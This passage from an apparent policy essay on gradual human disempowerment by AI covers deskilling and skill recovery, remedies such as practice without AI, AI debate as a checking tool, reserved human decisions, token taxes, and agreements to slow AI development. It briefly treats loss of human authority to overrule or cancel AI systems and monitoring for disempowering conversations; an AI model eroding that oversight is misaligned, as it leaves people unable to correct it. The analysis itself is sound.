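People's ability to reason may have declined before they began delegating to AI, rather than afterwards as in Sahoo's chain. In an international survey of adult skills, the share of Americans at or below the lowest level of literacy rose from 19% in 2017 to 28% in 2023, too early for chatbots to have contributed much. Institutions may also have been unresponsive already. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page studied 1,779 US policy questions from 1981 to 2002 and concluded that the majority of citizens generally lost when they disagreed with economic elites or organised interests.

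Both findings are less clear than they look. Some of the fall in literacy may reflect changes in the population and in who agreed to take the test, and reading is only one part of reasoning. Critics of Gilens and Page pointed out that middle-income and rich Americans agreed on about nine in ten of the questions, so the study depends on the small number on which they disagreed.

The order matters because many remedies rely on alert voters and capable regulators. If both were already scarce, the remedies would fail sooner than Sahoo expects. Weak skills could also speed up delegation. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) found that people with less confidence in their own answers asked an AI assistant for complete solutions more often. Weak skills and delegation could therefore reinforce each other, whichever came first. But if bad schooling caused much of the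 decline, better schooling could reverse it, and a government could start on that today without controlling AI.

### Could people learn the skills again?

People have recovered skills that their institutions had dropped. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars in the mid-2000s and brought it back about ten years later, because an enemy might disrupt satellite navigation. Restoring it was fairly easy, since merchant sailors had never stopped learning the skill.

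Recovery is slower when nobody has kept the skill. In the 2000s the US government wanted to refurbish some of its nuclear warheads but found that it no longer knew how to make one of their materials, code-named Fogbank. It had kept few records, and almost everyone who had worked on production had retired or left. Engineers needed years and tens of millions of dollars to recover the process. They eventually discovered that the old material had depended on an impurity whose importance its makers hadn't recognised, so even perfect records of what the makers knew would have left it out.

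*AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, describes deskilling as the easiest kind of harm to reverse in principle, because a hospital can bring back the practice that AI displaced. It is also the easiest to see, because a doctor's earlier results show what she could do before. Neither advantage applies to trainees who never learned the skill.

AI could help with the teaching. Maier and colleagues cite research in which AI tutors that followed good teaching practice outperformed active learning in a classroom. Fogbank's engineers had no such help, and a town that wanted accountants again might train them faster than any town could today. But AI assistance can get in the way of learning. *Brainrot* (2026) cites evidence that people who rely on it for a new skill are worse at spotting AI's limitations and more confident in its abilities. People who learned accounting only from the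 system whose budgets they wanted to check might also learn its mistakes. Old textbooks or a tutor from a different developer would be safer.

Cost may be a greater obstacle than difficulty. Suppose a town needs five people who can check its budget, and each takes three years to train at $60,000 a year. That comes to $900,000, for a job that AI does for $20,000 a year. Any council could find the money over time, but each would have a reason to leave the expense to the next. Gutoreva and colleagues describe a "Sovereignty Trap", in which the cost of regaining independent judgement becomes prohibitive. The trap would result from the council's priorities, which a serious failure of the AI system might suddenly change.

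Lost authority is harder to recover than lost competence. A council that has forgotten accounting can still order a training course, but one that can no longer cancel its AI contract or overrule the system may have to ask whoever controls the system to give that power back.

### Protecting competence

Remedies for lost competence try to keep people thinking while they use AI, or have them sometimes work without it. AI tutors that withheld answers protected learning in the Turkish school trial, but Maier and colleagues say this approach can discourage weaker students and make them depend on the system more. They add that students can get around the restriction if they have another chatbot that answers everything.

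Maier and colleagues therefore tried to change what people asked for. They had 704 people practise fractions and then answer six questions without AI. During practice, most had an assistant that offered guidance by default and gave a full solution only if they asked for it. Some also received feedback between exercises on how much help they had requested and what that meant for their learning. Others could earn 10 points for solving a problem with only general guidance or no help, five if they asked for an intermediate result, and one if they asked for the whole answer.

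The feedback roughly halved the odds that people would request a full answer. Averaged across the groups, people who received the feedback got about 66% of the final questions right, compared with 60% for AI users who didn't and 65% for people who had practised without AI. The points made people use the assistant less, but Maier and colleagues found no evidence that they learned more.

These results are encouraging but uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the odds of a correct answer runs from 0.98 to 2.33 times the odds without feedback, so it narrowly includes no effect. The experiment took place in one online session, and people may stop reading such messages after seeing them many times.

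Adding feedback costs a developer little, but the developer may lose users to a rival that just gives the answer. *Who's in Charge?* found that people often rate potentially disempowering conversations above average, so a company that relies on user ratings may drop the feature. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all offer learning modes that ask guiding questions. A school can require students to use one in class, but students can choose whether to use it at home.

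Competing companies can keep up regular practice without AI more easily when a regulator requires it of all of them. Airline pilots have to pass regular tests in simulators, and in 2013 the US aviation regulator also urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often. An airline doesn't lose passengers by testing its pilots if its rivals have to do the same. Flying has become very safe, but nobody can say how much of this is due to practice, because many other things have improved too.

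Some ways of practising without AI would harm patients. Suppose doctors find growths in 34% of patients when they use AI and 28% when they don't. A hospital that did one examination in ten without AI would miss growths in about six more patients out of every 1,000 than if it always used AI. Radiologists can practise without this risk, because a scan doesn't change between readings. A radiologist could write down her own reading before she sees the AI's, though this would take extra time.

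Exams without AI, by contrast, give students a reason to learn. If only one university introduced them, it might lose applicants to universities with easier exams, or it might attract applicants because employers trusted its degrees. The exams matter only as long as somebody wants people who can work without AI, and that demand might come to depend on laws such as those that require a doctor's signature.

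### Protecting contribution

A skilled person contributes nothing if she can't find the AI's mistakes, so another group of remedies gives people better tools for checking its work. Gutoreva and colleagues blame unstructured delegation rather than AI use itself, and suggest requiring AI systems to justify their claims, show how uncertain they are and draw on a range of sources. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* cites research in which people relied on AI less blindly when they had to ask for its help.

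AI systems can also check one another in front of a human judge. Khan and colleagues tested this in a 2024 experiment, with systems far weaker than today's. Two AI debaters argued for different answers to a question about a story, and a person who couldn't read the story chose between them. The judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who had no help. This shows that people can judge claims about something they haven't studied, but the debaters had read the story and might have done at least as well alone, so it doesn't show that the judges improved on AI.

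Good tools could make human review worthwhile again. The radiologist whose AI system had a 1% error rate corrected 60 of its 100 errors in 10,000 scans but changed 198 correct readings to wrong ones. If a checking tool let her correct 90 errors and spoil only 20 correct readings, the hospital would have 30 errors in total, compared with 100 without her review.

The hospital would buy such a tool even if its rivals didn't, because the tool improves its results. This makes tools for contribution easier to sustain under competition than almost any other remedy. But the hospital could also connect the tool directly to the AI system and ask whether the radiologist still adds anything. If the tool found most of the errors, she might not. Better tools can prolong human contribution as long as people notice things the tools miss, but each improvement makes that rarer.

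### Protecting authority

Governments could reserve some decisions for people. jesswhittles, in *Maybe job displacement is an extreme risk*, suggests asking which kinds of job humanity should keep to retain power, for example in politics, infrastructure and parts of the economy, as distinct from whose jobs to protect for the workers' own sake. Sahoo proposes that people should deliberate about the most important decisions even when AI would decide better, because the ability fades without use. Sahoo would also let only a supermajority change the budgets of institutions that prevent disasters, so that the money isn't spent on each new crisis.

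The main support for these proposals is Sahoo's own model. In it, protected budgets alone delay the threshold from about 18 years to 38, and the full set of reforms allows capacity to recover. The equation above can't produce a recovery, so that result must depend on something the paper doesn't specify.

In jury trials, the law reserves a decision for ordinary people. These trials are slow and expensive, but they have lasted for centuries, partly because courts don't compete for customers. Yet a right to a jury doesn't ensure that juries decide many cases. According to the Pew Research Center, about 2% of defendants in US federal criminal cases went to trial in 2018, and 90% pleaded guilty. Pleading guilty is quicker and usually brings a lighter sentence. Decisions reserved for humans can lose most of their importance in this way without anyone abolishing them, and human approval of AI decisions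 is often a weak check to begin with.

A country that reserves many decisions for humans may also fall behind if other countries don't do the same. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if only some countries give up the economic benefits of AI, the most powerful economies could be those whose people have the least influence. They add that companies have stronger reasons to evade rules that sacrifice more value, and they expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps.

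**Rights to contest** let people challenge a decision after AI has made it. In Australia, the government's Robodebt scheme used automated income averaging to demand welfare repayments from more than 400,000 people, many of whom owed nothing. Legal challenges ended it, but only after about four years. Lawyers could explain the error to a court because it was simple. The scheme assumed that people had earned the same amount every fortnight. A decision based on thousands of factors would be much harder to challenge without another AI system's help.

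Sahoo thinks formal appeals can do harm by making institutions look accountable while almost no appeal succeeds. That is a good reason to publish success rates and have people outside the institution hear the appeals. Appeals cost money and slow decisions down, so a company is unlikely to offer strong ones if its competitors don't. A law that covers every company in a market removes this competitive disadvantage, but the country as a whole would still be at a disadvantage.

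**Taxes** could replace the revenue that governments lose when people stop earning wages. Irwin and colleagues propose a "token tax" on the use of AI models. At a 10% rate, a company would owe the government 10 cents for every $1 it billed for tokens. The cloud provider that runs the model would count the tokens. If it couldn't, the government would apply a standard rate based on average use, and as a last resort auditors would inspect the model. Each country would tax the AI use within its borders, which would make it harder for companies to avoid the tax by moving profits abroad.

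Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass the tax soon, before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. But Irwin and colleagues present it as a subject for research, and no country's experience yet shows whether it works. People could avoid the tax by running models on their own computers, a problem the researchers leave open. The tax would also exempt AI that businesses use as an input, so an insurer that replaced its assessors with AI would presumably pay nothing extra. And if citizens bought AI services with money from the state, the state would hardly depend on its citizens.

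**Ownership schemes** give people a direct share of the income. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. When politicians asked in 1999 whether they could spend some of the fund's earnings on government, 83% of voters said no. People clearly defend such payments, and can do so while their votes count. But the governor cut the dividend by about half in 2016, and its size has depended on political bargaining ever since. jesswhittles also points out that income isn't the same as power. Shares with voting rights would come closer to giving people power, if the owners did some of their own thinking before voting.

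### Agreements to slow development

Slower AI development would give people more time to use the other remedies. In July 2026, at least 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed the letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It warns that automated AI research could advance faster than anyone can understand or control, and asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

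The letter's signatories ask for the ability to slow down if that becomes necessary, not for a pause, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* and other reports. They include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and, according to Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, added that companies should start designing the mechanisms without waiting for the government.

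Companies face the same problem as the two haulage firms. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports a growing consensus that no company can risk slowing down alone. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, wrote beside his signature on the letter that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". An agreement could change this by assuring each company that its rivals would slow down too, but only if somebody could check, and the letter says the world lacks the tools for that.

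Governments have shown that they can delay particular models. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials judged it to have similar capabilities. But controlling access to a finished model is easier than controlling research inside a company, and in these cases one government was regulating companies under its jurisdiction.

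On 12 September 2026, the four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Three days later, the Council on Foreign Relations published Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, which explains why the companies' competing incentives could still make a slowdown unlikely. Endorsing a slower pace requires little of a company until it has to give up something its rivals could take.

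Scientists have voluntarily paused research before. In 1974 leading biologists called for a halt to certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and researchers largely complied until they had safety guidelines. But the halt was short, and far less money depended on those experiments than depends on AI.

Even a successful agreement would affect Ghost-H only indirectly. It would limit how fast AI improves, but companies and governments could go on handing decisions to the systems they already had. The extra years would help if people used them to train accountants, test human review and decide which powers to keep.

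### How could people notice the loss early?

Sahoo proposes five warning signs, and Kulveit and colleagues suggest metrics for the economy, culture and the state. The table lists some from each. Most of these indicators could also change for harmless reasons.

| Indicator | Proposed by | What it might reveal | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time people need for a decision, compared with AI | Sahoo | Growing pressure to leave people out | AI got faster, but people still decide |
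| How long experts on prevention stay in their jobs | Sahoo | Institutions losing people who understand slow problems | Better pay elsewhere |
| How often people challenge AI's recommendations | Sahoo | People giving up or losing the ability | The recommendations improved |
| Policy moving towards aims no group of voters supports | Sahoo | Decisions escaping human control | Lobbying, or a badly worded poll |
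| AI's share of GDP, separate from labour and capital | Kulveit and colleagues | The economy needing people less | People may still direct the AI |
| Share of major company decisions made mainly by AI | Kulveit and colleagues | Managers losing influence | Companies may define "mainly" differently |
| Complexity of legislation | Kulveit and colleagues | Laws that people can't follow unaided | Laws were complicated before AI |

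AI companies could also watch for warning signs in conversations. *Who's in Charge?* found that the risk of disempowerment was higher when users showed severe signs of vulnerability, which happened in about one conversation in 300. The risk was also higher when users showed signs of treating Claude as an authority over them. A company could track these signs across millions of conversations without waiting for anyone to report harm.

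Nearly all these indicators concern H, the influence people have now. To learn about Q, a town could prepare its budget without AI every few years as a drill, and record how long this took and how many mistakes it made. It could also count the residents who can teach accounting and note how soon they will retire. A hospital could insert known errors into the AI's readings, with safeguards for patients, and count how many its radiologists catch.

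Such measurements are most useful if they start early. The adult literacy survey showed a fall by 2023 only because researchers had tested Americans in earlier years. No comparable record exists of how well councils, courts or hospitals worked without AI.
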